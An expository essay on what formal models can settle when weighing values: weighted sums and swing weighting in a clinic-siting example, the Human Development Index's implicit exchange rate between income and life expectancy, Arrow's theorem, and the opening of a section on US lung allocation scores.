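# What formal models can and cannot settle when values must be weighed against each other

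## What it takes to weigh values and combine them

Multi-criteria decision analysis, cost-benefit analysis, composite indices and theories of choice under moral uncertainty are formal methods for comparing options that differ in more than one important way. Governments use them to choose between roads or set limits on pollution, hospitals use them to decide who receives a scarce organ, and the United Nations uses one to rank countries by health, schooling and income. Philosophers have built similar models for a person who does not know which moral view is right. In each case, someone describes the options in numbers or rankings and then combines these into a verdict. This reveals trade-offs that people otherwise make without noticing, as well as inconsistencies between their choices. People disagree about how far the arithmetic can also settle which trade-offs are right.

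A *value* is something that makes an outcome worth wanting, such as survival, fairness or pleasure. An *option* is a course of action open to the chooser. A *criterion* is one respect in which options can be scored and compared. For example, *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), the Government Analysis Function's handbook for British civil servants, uses calls handled per hour as the criterion for how well a crisis response centre's systems perform. This criterion is narrower than the value behind it, because a centre can handle many calls per hour but handle them badly.

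### Two sites for a clinic

Suppose a town council must choose between two sites for a new clinic. The mill site has room for nine doctors but is at the edge of town, so building there would shorten the average patient's journey by only two minutes. The station site has room for five doctors and would shorten the journey by eight minutes. More is better on both criteria, and neither site is ahead on both.

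The usual way to combine the scores is a weighted sum. The council multiplies each score by a *weight*, a number for how much that criterion counts, and adds up the results; by convention the weights themselves add up to 1. If w is the weight on doctors, the weight on minutes is 1 − w, and the totals are:

- Mill site: 9w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 7w
- Station site: 5w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 3w

The two totals are equal when w is 0.6. Below that the station site wins, above it the mill site.

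| Weight on doctors | Weight on minutes saved | Mill site | Station site | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | Station |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 6.2 | Tie |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 6.9 | 5.9 | Mill |

Every pair of weights implies an *exchange rate*, which economists call the marginal rate of substitution. *Common mistakes in making value trade-offs* (2002), an article in operations research, defines it as how much the chooser must gain on one objective to make up for a loss on another. At the tipping point, each doctor adds 0.6 to the total and each minute adds 0.4, so one doctor is worth a minute and a half. A councillor who has never thought about weights can still say whether they would give up one doctor to save every patient a minute and a half.

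Suppose the council settles on weights of 0.7 for doctors and 0.3 for the journey, which favour the mill site. If a clerk then re-enters the journey savings in seconds, as 120 and 480, the same weights give the mill site 42.3 and the station site 147.5. The station site now wins, although nothing in the town has changed, because the new unit alters the exchange rate between doctors and journey time. A doctor used to be worth two and a third minutes and is now worth two and a third seconds. To express its original judgement in seconds, the council would have to cut the journey weight, relative to the weight on doctors, to a sixtieth of what it was, which gives weights of roughly 0.993 and 0.007. A statement like "we gave doctors 70 per cent of the weight" is therefore meaningless unless the scales are also given.

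### Why "importance" makes a bad weight

Analysts usually try to avoid the problem of units by putting every criterion on a common scale, with 0 for the worst level and 100 for the best. On that scale the mill site scores 100 for doctors and 0 for the journey, and the station site scores the reverse. The two sites now tie when the weight on doctors is 0.5 instead of 0.6, but the exchange rate at the tie is still four doctors for six minutes, or a minute and a half per doctor.

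The weight no longer depends on the unit, but it now depends on the range between worst and best. Suppose the council gives doctors a weight of 0.6 and the journey 0.4, and the mill site wins by 60 to 40. Then a farmer offers a field with room for five doctors and a saving of fourteen minutes, which extends the journey scale. If the council leaves its weights alone, the mill site scores 60, the field 40 and the station site 20. But the 40 points for the journey now cover twelve minutes instead of six, so a doctor is worth four and a half minutes instead of two and a quarter, even though no councillor has changed their mind. If the councillors still think a doctor is worth two and a quarter minutes, they must change the weights to about 0.43 and 0.57, and the field wins by 57 to 43.

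People do make this mistake. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* compared several ways of getting weights from people in two experiments, and found that when people stated directly how important each criterion was, their weights did not change with the range at all. The Government Analysis Function rejects this practice. Its example is safety, which people tend to weight very heavily because it sounds so important, even when the safest and least safe options hardly differ.

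The remedy is *swing weighting*. The analyst asks people to imagine an option that is at its worst on every criterion and to say which one criterion they would most like to raise from worst to best. That improvement, or swing, gets the highest rating. People rate the other swings against it, and the analyst rescales the ratings to add up to 1. For the clinic, people would judge whether going from five doctors to nine matters more than raising the minutes saved from two to fourteen.

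Even with sound weights, a weighted sum rests on two further assumptions. The first is about how value changes along each scale. The clinic example treats every extra minute as equally important, which may be false. In the civil servants' handbook, going from 80 to 100 calls an hour is worth 50 points, but going from 180 to 200 is worth only about ten. The second assumption is that the exchange rate between two criteria does not depend on the level of a third. If a councillor says that the trade-off between doctors and minutes depends on whether a bus stops at the door, this assumption fails, and the handbook warns analysts not to dismiss such an answer.

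### Scales and orderings

Adding scores makes sense only if the differences between them mean something. What the numbers on a criterion mean is its *scale type*, and the standard definitions turn on how far one may change the numbers without losing information. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, set them out for theories that rank acts by the strength of the reasons for them, but they apply to any measurement:

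- On an *ordinal* scale only the order counts. Any change that keeps the order is harmless, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 50, 51 carry the same information.
- On an *interval* scale differences can be compared as well. One may replace every score x by kx + c, where k is positive.
- On a *ratio* scale there is also a real zero. One may only multiply, replacing x by kx.

Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, illustrates interval and ratio scales with household instruments. A Fahrenheit thermometer gives an interval scale, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, while a yardstick gives a ratio scale, so a two-foot stick is twice as long as a one-foot stick. If the council knew only which site was better on each criterion, it could score the journeys as 1 and 0 or, just as accurately, as 10 and 0. With fixed weights, that choice could decide the winner, so a weighted sum needs at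 least interval scales. The total is usually only on an interval scale too, so a score of 80 does not mean twice the benefit of a score of 40.

An ordering is *complete* if, for any two options, one is at least as good as the other. It is a *partial ordering* if it leaves some pairs unranked. Without any weights, the council can rank the field site above the station site, because the field has as many doctors and saves more minutes. Decision analysts say that the field *dominates* the station. The mill site remains unranked against both. Once the council assigns weights, every pair is ranked, because each site's score is a real number and any two real numbers can be compared. This completeness comes from the arithmetic and is not evidence that the values behind the numbers rank every pair.

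### Combining across values, uncertainty and people

The weighted sum is one *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns several scores or rankings into one. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) distinguishes three purposes for such rules. Much confusion comes from using a rule for one purpose and treating the result as if it had served another.

A rule may combine *values*. One example is a content moderation system that must decide whether to remove a post with the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child in wartime. Removal is favourable for protecting children, unfavourable for preserving a historical document, and neutral with respect to the picture's public domain status. Leaving the post up is unfavourable on the first consideration and favourable on the other two. If the rule counts favourable marks, leaving the post up wins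 by two to one. If it looks only at the most decisive consideration for each option, both can be marked unfavourable, which makes a tie. If any unfavourable mark is a veto, both options may be impermissible. The outcome depends on the rule even though the marks stay the same. Adding up the welfare of different people also combines values, because a single evaluator does the adding.

A rule may combine *uncertain outcomes*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a well-known case in which a physician, Jill, has a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Suppose a cure is worth +100, death −100 and partial relief +90. The standard rule, expected utility, multiplies the value of each possible outcome by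 its probability and adds the results. Drugs B and C each come to 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, and drug A comes to 90. Under this rule, Jill should prescribe drug A, even though she knows that one of the other two would be better. Expected utility has the same form as the weighted sum, with probabilities as the weights.

Some philosophers extend this rule from outcomes to moral theories, assigning each theory a probability of being right. The problem of units is harder here, because one theory's scores may have no fixed relation to another's. MacAskill and colleagues recommend using plain expected value only when the theories share a unit, and they spend much of their book on cases where the theories do not.

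Finally, a rule may combine the preferences or judgements of different *people*. Suppose the council has five members and is again choosing between the two original sites, scored in doctors and minutes. Three members put a weight of 0.5 on doctors, and two put 0.9. If they vote, the station site wins by three to two. If they average their weights, they get 0.66, which is above the tipping point, and the mill site wins. Both procedures are defensible, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can meet all of even a short list of reasonable conditions. Baum and Slavkovik argue that asking the public does not avoid moral questions, because somebody still has to decide who takes part, how to record their views and which procedure to apply, and these are moral decisions too.

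### No common unit, and no comparison

Two values are *incommensurable* if no common unit can measure both. Chang gives pleasure and fairness as an example. Nobody can say that fairness is 20 units more valuable than pleasure, or that a fair tax is worth three times as much as a slice of blueberry pie. Two options are *incomparable* if neither is better and they are not equally good, nor related in any other positive way. Options are comparable or incomparable only in a particular respect. Two paintings may be incomparable in beauty, for example, even though one would plainly fetch more at auction.

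It is tempting to slide from the first idea to the second. Chang's argument against doing so is short. One thing can rank above another on a list of priorities even if no unit measures the gap, or the gap may be measurable only roughly. Her history of the word has a handy picture of this. The Pythagoreans found that no ratio of whole numbers expresses the diagonal of a square in terms of its side, yet anyone can see that the diagonal is longer. (The picture is imperfect, as she points out, because the real numbers do provide a common scale for the two.)

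Writers use "incommensurable" in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* applies it to options when neither is better and they are not equally good. This definition leaves room for parity, a further relation Chang proposes, in which two such options remain comparable. Chang's terms are more useful for judging models. The objection that money and health have no common unit is an objection to putting both on one scale, and does not by itself show that nobody can rank the options.

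### Not knowing, and there being nothing to know

A council may be unsure of its weights for two different reasons. One is *moral uncertainty*. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a pleasant meal out or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts, but she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, or therefore whether it is permissible to go to the restaurant. There may well be an answer that she has failed to find.

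The other reason is *moral indeterminacy*, where no fact settles the matter even for someone who knows everything relevant. Williams, in *Indeterminate Oughts*, describes a person who can donate a bag of goods either to a shop that raises money for the homeless or to one that raises money for the arts. It may be clear how much suffering the money would relieve and how much art it would make possible. On the view Williams adopts, there is still no fact about how much extra art is worth one more night of somebody sleeping rough.

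Both cases differ from ordinary ignorance. Williams illustrates the difference with two examples. Someone who cannot remember whether they made a promise at a party is missing a fact about the party. Someone who recalls every word, and knows that the words were only a borderline case of promising, is missing no such fact and seems to have nothing left to investigate. Some philosophers reject this contrast. On Timothy Williamson's account of vagueness, borderline cases have answers that nobody can discover, so indeterminacy is a kind of uncertainty.

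The arithmetic looks the same under moral uncertainty and indeterminacy. The *admissible weights* are those that the councillors' values, or the moral facts, do not rule out. If the admissible weights for doctors run from 0.65 to 0.8, the mill site wins at every one of them, and the council need not narrow the range. If they run from 0.5 to 0.7, they fall on both sides of the tipping point, and the calculation cannot settle the choice. Under moral uncertainty, one of those weights may be right, and more thought or better arguments might identify it, but under indeterminacy no single weight is right, so the council must choose on some other basis.

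### Three questions for any model

The clinic model gives an exact condition: the mill site is better if a doctor is worth more than a minute and a half of the average journey. Among other things, the model assumes that nothing else about the sites matters and that average journey time is an adequate measure. An average saving of eight minutes could mean sixteen minutes for half the patients and none for the rest, and the totals would be the same. The civil servants' handbook divides the work of supplying what the model lacks between experts, who say how each option performs, and "decision stakeholders", who say how much they care. A surveyor can supply the figures of nine doctors and two minutes, but the exchange rate between doctors and minutes has to come from the councillors, or from whoever gave them the authority to choose.

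## The Human Development Index and the hidden price of a year of life

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) compares countries in much the way the council compared clinic sites. Its Human Development Index, which dates from 1990, combines life expectancy, schooling and income into one number between 0 and 1. UNDP devised it to draw attention away from income alone. UNDP's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends using the index to question national policies, for example by asking why two countries with the same income per head have different results in health and schooling.

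Any index that combines income with life expectancy sets an exchange rate between them, even if nobody chose it. UNDP never discussed that rate in its annual reports during the index's first twenty years. In 2010, a World Bank economist calculated that the rate for Zimbabwe was 51 cents per year of life.

### From four measurements to one number

The current limits for each measurement come from UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025):

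| Dimension | Measurement | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Life expectancy at birth | 20 years | 85 years |
| Schooling | Years of schooling a child can expect | 0 | 18 |
| Schooling | Average years of schooling among adults | 0 | 15 |
| Income | Gross national income per head, in 2021 dollars | $100 | $75,000 |

To turn a measurement into a score, UNDP subtracts the minimum and divides by the distance from minimum to maximum. Benin's life expectancy of 60.8 years is 40.8 above the minimum, out of a possible 65, so its health score is 0.628. The schooling score is the average of the scores for the two schooling measurements, which for Benin is 0.396. The income figures allow for differences in prices between countries, and UNDP takes their logarithms before scoring them, so that a doubling of income adds the same amount at every level. An extra $1,000 therefore raises the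 score much more in a poor country than in a rich one. Benin's income of $3,806 scores 0.550.

Until 2010, UNDP took the arithmetic mean of the three scores, adding them up and dividing by three. It now takes the geometric mean, multiplying them and taking the cube root, which gives Benin 0.515. The change matters most for countries with very uneven scores. A country scoring 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has the same arithmetic mean as one scoring 0.7 on everything, but its geometric mean is only 0.62.

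UNDP made the change because the arithmetic mean treats the dimensions as perfect substitutes, so a gain of 0.1 in one score always makes up for a loss of 0.1 in another, however low the second already is. The 2010 report also claimed that poor performance in any dimension would now show directly in the index, but Anand (2018) points out in *Recasting Human Development Measures* that it always had. The new formula added a penalty for imbalance, which changed the price of a year of life.

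### Deriving the exchange rate

If schooling is fixed, a country's index under the geometric mean stays the same as long as (L − 20) × ln(Y/100) does, where L is life expectancy and Y is income. The two maxima only divide this product by a constant, so they don't affect which combinations of L and Y give the same index.

Losing a year of life reduces the first factor by a fraction 1/(L − 20). One extra dollar increases the second by a fraction 1/(Y × ln(Y/100)). The number of dollars that makes up for the lost year is the first fraction divided by the second:

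**Y × ln(Y/100) / (L − 20)**

For a country with an income of $1,000 and a life expectancy of 60, this is 1,000 × 2.303 / 40, or about $58. For a country with $60,000 and 80 years, it is 60,000 × 6.397 / 60, or about $6,400. These are rates for small changes. To make up for the loss of a whole year, the two countries would need slightly more, about $61 and $6,900. In both cases the sum is extra income per person per year, for as long as life expectancy stays lower. (Regulators who put a money value on a reduced risk of death are estimating something else, namely what people will pay for it.)

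The arithmetic mean also implies an exchange rate between income and life expectancy, but this one depends on the maxima. With the current limits, a year of life is worth Y × 6.62 / 65, or about 10 per cent of income in every country.

| Country | Income | Life expectancy | Rate, geometric mean | Rate, arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor example | $1,000 | 60 | $58 (6% of income) | $100 (10%) |
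| Benin | $3,806 | 60.8 | $340 (9%) | $390 (10%) |
| Rich example | $60,000 | 80 | $6,400 (11%) | $6,100 (10%) |

So even under the old formula, a year of life had a much higher dollar value in rich countries, simply because an extra dollar raises the index less there. The geometric mean widens the gap. The rich country in the example has 60 times the income of the poor one, but its exchange rate between dollars and years of life is about 110 times as high.

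UNDP ignores income above $75,000 per person, a limit that nine countries, including Norway, Qatar and Singapore, exceeded in 2023. A country just below the limit with a life expectancy of 82 has a rate of about $8,000 for a year of life, but above the limit no amount of extra income makes up for any loss of life expectancy.

### Fifty-one cents in Zimbabwe

Martin Ravallion, the World Bank economist, reported in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) that the new index's implicit value for an extra year of life ranged from $0.51 in Zimbabwe to $8,800 in Qatar. The second-lowest value was $5.51, in Liberia. In a longer account, *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), he explained that a policy that raised Zimbabwe's income by 52 cents per person per year and cut life expectancy by a year would raise the country's score. The value was over 17,000 times higher in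 the richest country than in the poorest, though average income was only 460 times higher. Under the old formula, the two ratios would have been equal.

Zimbabwe's figure was so low because its income, $176, was only $13 above the index's 2010 minimum of $163. One more dollar therefore increased its income score by about 7 per cent, whereas another year of life expectancy increased its health score by less than 4 per cent. Ravallion calculated that Zimbabwe would need a life expectancy of 154 years to match the HDI of the Democratic Republic of Congo, the next country up. If UNDP had used its current minimum of $100, Zimbabwe's figure would have been nearly $4, more than seven times as high, without any change in the country itself.

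Francisco Rodríguez, then head of research at the UNDP office that produces the index, gave two replies. The first was that imperfect substitution is a virtue. He argued that a country should put more emphasis on health after a health crisis such as an HIV epidemic, and that under the old formula it would not. This is a good argument against the arithmetic mean, but it fits Zimbabwe poorly. Zimbabwe had a severe HIV epidemic and a life expectancy of about 47, yet the new formula still put almost all the emphasis on income, because income was even closer to its minimum than life expectancy was. Ravallion answered that an index can have imperfect substitution without such extreme trade-offs, and he recommended one devised by the economist Satya Chakravarty.

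In the second reply, Rodríguez argued that the index measures *capabilities*, meaning what people are able to do and be, and was never meant to measure welfare. On this view, income matters only as a means to capabilities, and more of it adds little once people have food, shelter and clothing. The huge ratio between Qatar and Zimbabwe therefore reflects how little an extra dollar expands capabilities in Qatar, and has no bearing on what a life is worth.

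That explains much of the ratio, but it explains less about the 51 cents, because that figure compares money and life within one country. On Rodríguez's reading, the index implies that 52 cents a year expands a Zimbabwean's capabilities by more than an extra year of life does. This is still a trade-off between income and longevity, and it needs a defense. Ravallion (2011) argued that if UNDP believed growth was the overwhelming issue for Zimbabwe, it should make that case openly and not leave the conclusion to a side effect of the formula.

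### Should a year count the same everywhere?

Sudhir Anand, who worked with the economist Amartya Sen on the theory behind the index, wants the index to return to the arithmetic mean. Under the old formula, an extra year of life expectancy added the same number of points to any country's index, but under the new one it adds more where people are richer and better educated. Anand thinks this violates a basic principle of human development, that claims to life are universal. His objection does not depend on putting a dollar value on a year of life.

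He also shows that the geometric mean can hide changes, though UNDP introduced it partly to keep them from going unnoticed. If a country scores 0.5 for health, 0.4 for schooling and 0 for income, raising its health score to 0.8 lifts the arithmetic mean from 0.3 to 0.4. The geometric mean stays at 0 because it multiplies the scores together and the income score is 0.

Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, answers that Anand treats two separate questions as one. The first is how much an extra year benefits the person who lives it. The answer can reasonably depend on living conditions, since anyone would rather spend an extra year in comfort than in poverty. The second is whose gains should come first, and a society that cares about inequality gives priority to people who are badly off. So an extra year might add less to Zimbabwe's index than to Italy's and still be more urgent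 to provide. UNDP publishes national scores but no rule for combining them into an assessment of the whole world. The numbers look shocking when readers supply their own rule by treating an index point as equally important everywhere.

Fleurbaey's distinction answers the charge that the index ranks Italian lives above Zimbabwean ones. It does not answer Ravallion's complaint, because priority between countries has no effect on the trade-off inside Zimbabwe. Fleurbaey addresses that trade-off with a separate argument. Economists often model the value of a life as the number of years lived multiplied by the value of each year, and the index has nearly the same form. If each year is barely worth living, an extra year adds little value, while a small improvement in every year adds a lot.

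The reasoning holds, but it depends entirely on the choice of income floor. To accept 51 cents, one has to believe that life on $163 a year has almost no value to the person living it. UNDP never argued for that. It took the $163 from Zimbabwe's income in 2008. Fleurbaey proposes instead to ask people how they would trade longevity, education and income in their own lives, and he would allow the answers to differ between countries. The index could still compare countries, because each one's score would be the level of development, equal on all three dimensions, that is equivalent to its actual situation under its own weights.

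### Which changes of scale are harmless

The dispute over the floor is about scale types. Because the index is a geometric mean, multiplying every country's score on one dimension by the same positive number multiplies every country's index by a common factor. The ranking stays the same. UNDP can therefore count life expectancy in months, or raise the maximum from 85 to 95, without changing the order of any two countries below the limits. But moving a minimum adds a constant to the scores, which can change the ranking.

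Suppose that two countries have the same schooling. Country A has an income of $300 and a life expectancy of 60, and country B has $400 and 50 years. It is enough to compare (L − 20) × ln(Y/minimum income):

| Minimum income | Country A | Country B | Higher index |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 43.9 | 41.6 | A |
| $163 | 24.4 | 26.9 | B |

If the minimum income is that of the poorest country on record, as it was in 2010, the order of A and B depends on how poor a third country once was, even when nothing has changed in A or B.

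The arithmetic mean has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Adding a constant to one dimension's score changes every country's total equally, so the ranking stays the same. Stretching or shrinking a dimension changes its effective weight, as it did when the clerk re-entered the clinic's minutes in seconds. Anand suggests that a revived arithmetic index might measure life expectancy from 40 to 90 years and keep the income limits of 2010. A year of life would then be worth 13 per cent of income in every country, compared with 10 per cent under the present limits.

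A geometric mean therefore needs ratio scales, which have meaningful zeros. UNDP calls its minima "natural zeros", but its reasons for them vary in kind and quality. The minimum for life expectancy is 20 years because no country fell below that in the twentieth century. For income it is $100 because official statistics miss much of what very poor households grow and make for themselves. For schooling it is zero because societies can survive without formal education. That last reason counts against the formula, which gives a country with no schooling an index of zero, however long and comfortable its people's lives are. Fleurbaey would add a constant to schooling to represent what people learn from their families. He thinks a zero should mark a situation so bad that nothing else matters.

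Economists have also asked which general principles would force the choice of formula. One set of six axioms singles out the present one:

- A country that improves on all three dimensions gets a higher index.
- If two countries are equal on one dimension, its level does not affect which of them ranks higher.
- A country at the minimum on any dimension ranks no higher than any other country.
- An extra year of life or schooling adds the same to its own dimension's score at every level, and so does an equal percentage rise in income.
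- A country with the same score on all three dimensions has that score as its index.
- The three dimension scores are interchangeable.

Kawada, Nakamura and Otani (2019), in *An Axiomatic Foundation of the Multiplicative Human Development Index*, derive the same formula from different axioms, again with a condition about the lower limits. The arithmetic mean satisfies every axiom in the list except the third, so the choice between the two formulas depends on that axiom. It is a strong claim, because it implies that a rich, healthy country without schools would rank no higher than one at the minimum on everything. Few people would accept this as a description of any real country. It might be tolerable as a property of a formula if no country ever came near the minimum, but Zimbabwe did in 2010.

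Replacing the formula is harder than criticising it. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* compares the index with Chakravarty's alternatives and finds that the alternatives give more sensible trade-offs but the present index gives more sensible rankings, so trade-offs and rankings are evidently different tests of an index.

### Arrow's theorem with criteria in place of voters

Could UNDP avoid the whole argument about zeros and units by using only the order of countries on each dimension? Kenneth Arrow's theorem shows what this would cost. He stated it for voters, but the mathematics is the same if each "voter" is a criterion that ranks the options. Suppose there are at least three countries, and a rule turns their rankings on health, schooling and income into an overall ranking. The theorem sets four conditions:

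- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule gives a complete and consistent overall ranking for every possible combination of rankings on the criteria. Consistent here means that if A is above B and B above C, then A is above C.
- **Unanimity.** If A is above B on every criterion, A is above B overall.
- **Independence.** The overall order of A and B depends only on their order on each criterion, and not on where any third country stands.
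- **No dictator.** There is no criterion that always gets its way, so that whenever it puts one country above another, the overall ranking does too.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four. Any rule that meets the first three has a dictator.

The proof begins by showing that a criterion that prevails alone on one pair of countries decides every pair. Suppose health puts A above C, schooling and income both put C above A, and the overall ranking puts A above C. By independence, the overall ranking puts A above C whenever the criteria divide that way. Now add a country D that is below C on every criterion. Overall, A is above C because of health, and C is above D by unanimity, so A is above D. Schooling and income may rank A and D in any order, so health decides between A and D too. Repeating the step with other countries extends this result to every pair. The same reasoning works for a group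 of criteria that prevails together.

The last step is to show that some single criterion must prevail over the other two on at least one pair of countries. Suppose health ranks the countries A, B, C, while schooling and income both rank them B, C, A. All three put B above C, so the overall ranking does too. If it also puts A above C, health has prevailed alone. If not, C is at least level with A, so B is above A, and schooling and income have together prevailed over health. Their joint power then spreads to every pair. Now suppose schooling ranks the countries A, B, C, income ranks them B, C, A, and health ranks them C, A, B. Schooling and income agree that B is above C, so it is above C overall. If A is also above C, schooling has prevailed alone. If not, B is above A, and income has prevailed alone. In every case a single criterion prevails on some pair, and its power then spreads to every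 pair.

The underlying reason is that rankings do not record the size of gaps. A sensible person would put health first when the gap in life expectancy is thirty years and the gap in income is ten dollars, but would put income first when the income gap is large and the life expectancy gap is tiny. A rule that uses only rankings must treat the two cases alike.

Arrow's theorem can be avoided by measuring the gaps between countries, but Sen showed that interval scales alone are not enough. If the unit on each criterion is arbitrary, changing it can make a gap as large or small as one likes, so comparing gaps on different criteria still means nothing. A weighted sum makes the gaps comparable by fixing an exchange rate between the units. A geometric mean relies instead on real zeros, which make percentage differences meaningful. A's score can then be 10 per cent above B's on health and 5 per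 cent below it on income, whatever the units. Either formula can rank every pair of countries consistently and respect unanimity without letting any one dimension dictate the ranking. Independence also holds, now that the rule can use the two countries' scores, provided that no third country sets the limits of the scales. UNDP's present formula is therefore a legitimate way to avoid Arrow's theorem, but using it requires defending three zeros and three weights.

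### The same problem in science

Philosophers of science have argued over how far this result applies. The historian Thomas Kuhn held that scientists judge theories by shared criteria, such as accuracy, simplicity and scope, but have many reasonable ways of combining them and no shared algorithm for doing so. Samir Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, argued that if the criteria only rank theories, and Arrow's conditions are reasonable for science, there is no acceptable algorithm at all. He prefers the escape just described. Statisticians who choose between models measure fit and simplicity rather than just ranking the models on each, and their formulas set a rate at which better fit makes up for extra complexity.

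Michael Morreau replied in 2015 that the first condition should not apply to theories. A theory's simplicity does not change from one occasion to the next, as a voter's opinion may. If one theory is simpler than another, a rule does not have to handle combinations in which the other is simpler, and with fewer combinations to cover, acceptable rules may exist. The point is fair for theories but helps much less with ranking countries, because their order on life expectancy or income does change, and the rule has to work for next year's figures as well as this year's.

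A harder problem arises when criteria have different scale types. Suppose UNDP added political freedom to the index, and experts could rank countries by freedom but could not say how large the gaps between them were. Brian Hedden and Jacob Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, discuss a theorem by the mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya about such mixtures. If tiny changes in the scores must never make the overall ranking jump, then all the criteria that affect the result must share one scale type. UNDP would then have to rank countries by freedom alone or leave freedom out.

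Hedden and Nebel blame an overly strict idea of measurement rather than concluding that overall comparisons are meaningless. On that idea, the same formula has to give the same ranking after any permitted change of scale. The clinic example suggests a reason to relax this requirement. When the clerk changed minutes to seconds, the council could keep its judgement by adjusting its weights to match, and nobody would call the judgement meaningless just because it needed new weights. Relaxing the requirement removes an obstacle to combining freedom with income, but it does not establish how much income a given amount of freedom is worth.

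### Dashboards

A statistician can also publish the measurements side by side without combining them. The United Nations has taken this approach in its work on alternatives to gross domestic product (GDP). In May 2025 the Secretary-General appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP to recommend a limited set of indicators to complement GDP. In May 2026 the group published *Counting What Counts*, which proposes a dashboard. It has 31 indicators, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN expert group calls for global shift beyond GDP as progress measure*. Member states questioned the experts about the report on 22 June. A week later, according to the United Nations, member states were still discussing the scope of any negotiations between governments.

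The Human Development Index has meanwhile kept its geometric mean. UNDP's 2025 edition applied it to figures for 2023.

A dashboard has no hidden exchange rate, and it shows at once where a country is failing. It also leaves room for new concerns. In his introduction to the 2010 report, in a passage that Anand quotes, Sen warned against cramming ever more considerations into one number. But a dashboard gives no overall verdict when one country leads on some indicators and trails on others, which nearly always happens when there are many indicators. If three indicators were unrelated, the chance that either of two countries would lead on all of them would be one in four. With 31 unrelated indicators, it would be about one in a billion. Real indicators tend to move together, so the true figure is higher, but a complete lead would still be rare.

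Ministers who have to divide a budget between clinics and roads will weigh the indicators anyway, and a dashboard lets them do so without showing how. A dashboard is also harder to put in a headline than a single number. Klugman, Rodríguez and Choi (2011), who helped produce the index, defend it in *The HDI 2010* and attribute its popularity to its simplicity.

### Ranking only where the weights agree

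A middle course between one number and 31 is to choose a range of reasonable weights and rank two countries only if every set of weights in that range gives the same order. For example, the figures in UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025) put Seychelles ahead of Saint Kitts and Nevis on life expectancy, income and schooling, so it ranks higher whatever the weights. Its lead on schooling depends on the index counting no more than 18 expected years.

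Kuwait and Costa Rica are more difficult:

| Country | Life expectancy | Expected schooling | Adults' schooling | Income | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 80.4 | 15.9 | 7.6 | $56,612 | 0.852 |
| Costa Rica | 80.8 | 16.3 | 8.8 | $23,417 | 0.833 |

Costa Rica is ahead of Kuwait on every measure except income, yet Kuwait ranks ten places higher. The index is a geometric mean in which each dimension's score is raised to the power of its weight, and UNDP sets every weight at one third. If the weight on income falls below about a fifth, and health and schooling share the rest equally, Costa Rica overtakes Kuwait. If every dimension must have a weight of at least 30 per cent, Kuwait ranks higher under all permitted weights. If the minimum is 20 per cent, some permitted weights favour Costa Rica and others favour Kuwait, so the pair stays unranked.

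Such a partial ordering shows readers which places in the league table depend on a disputed judgement. However, it leaves some pairs unranked, which is inconvenient for anyone who must choose between them for a prize or a grant. Somebody also has to decide which weights are reasonable. Allowing all of them would leave unranked most of the pairs that a dashboard leaves unranked, while allowing only a narrow range comes close to imposing a single set. The zeros and the form of the average need to be varied as well as the weights. Doubling the weight on health relative to income would only have raised Zimbabwe's 51 cents to $1.02, whereas lowering the income floor to $100 would have raised it to nearly $4.

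The ranking of most countries hardly depends on the weights. Blancard and Hoarau (2011), in *Optimizing the new formulation of the United Nations' human development index*, derived weights from the data for 169 economies and got a ranking close to the official one, which they take as some support for equal weights. The result supports the ranking more than the weights, because countries with high incomes mostly have long lives and good schools too, so nearly any weights will put Norway above Benin. A government choosing between a hospital and a power station cannot rely on that correlation, because it has to give up some of one thing to get more of the other. Its choice depends on the exchange rate between the two, and a stable ranking of countries is no evidence that the rate is right.

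## Donor lungs in the United States: a published set of weights and the fight over it

The score that ranks Americans waiting for donor lungs affects people more directly than the Human Development Index does, because the patient with the highest score gets the first offer when lungs become available. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets national rules for allocating donated organs, introduced the score in March 2023 and publishes all its weights and formulas. Since late 2025, doctors, patients and federal officials have been arguing over one of the weights, which favors candidates whose hospital is close to the donor's.

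### From ratings to a rank

Under the earlier rules, a candidate just inside a circle around the donor's hospital could come ahead of a sicker one just outside it. The Composite Allocation Score has no such boundaries. It is a weighted sum of ratings from 0 to 1 on several attributes. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) lists the original weights:

| Attribute | Weight | What earns points |
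|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | 25 | Low expected survival over the next year without a transplant |
| Post-transplant survival | 25 | High expected survival over the five years after a transplant |
| Patient access | 25 | Being under 18 at registration (20); having once donated an organ (5) |
| Candidate biology | 15 | A blood type, antibodies or a height that rule out many donors (5 each) |
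| Placement efficiency | 10 | A short distance between the donor's hospital and the candidate's |

The formulas for the ratings matter as much as the weights. If d is the number of days a patient can expect to survive in the next year without a transplant, and s is the number in the five years after one, the points are:

- Waiting-list survival: 25 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24
- Post-transplant survival: 25 × s / 1,826

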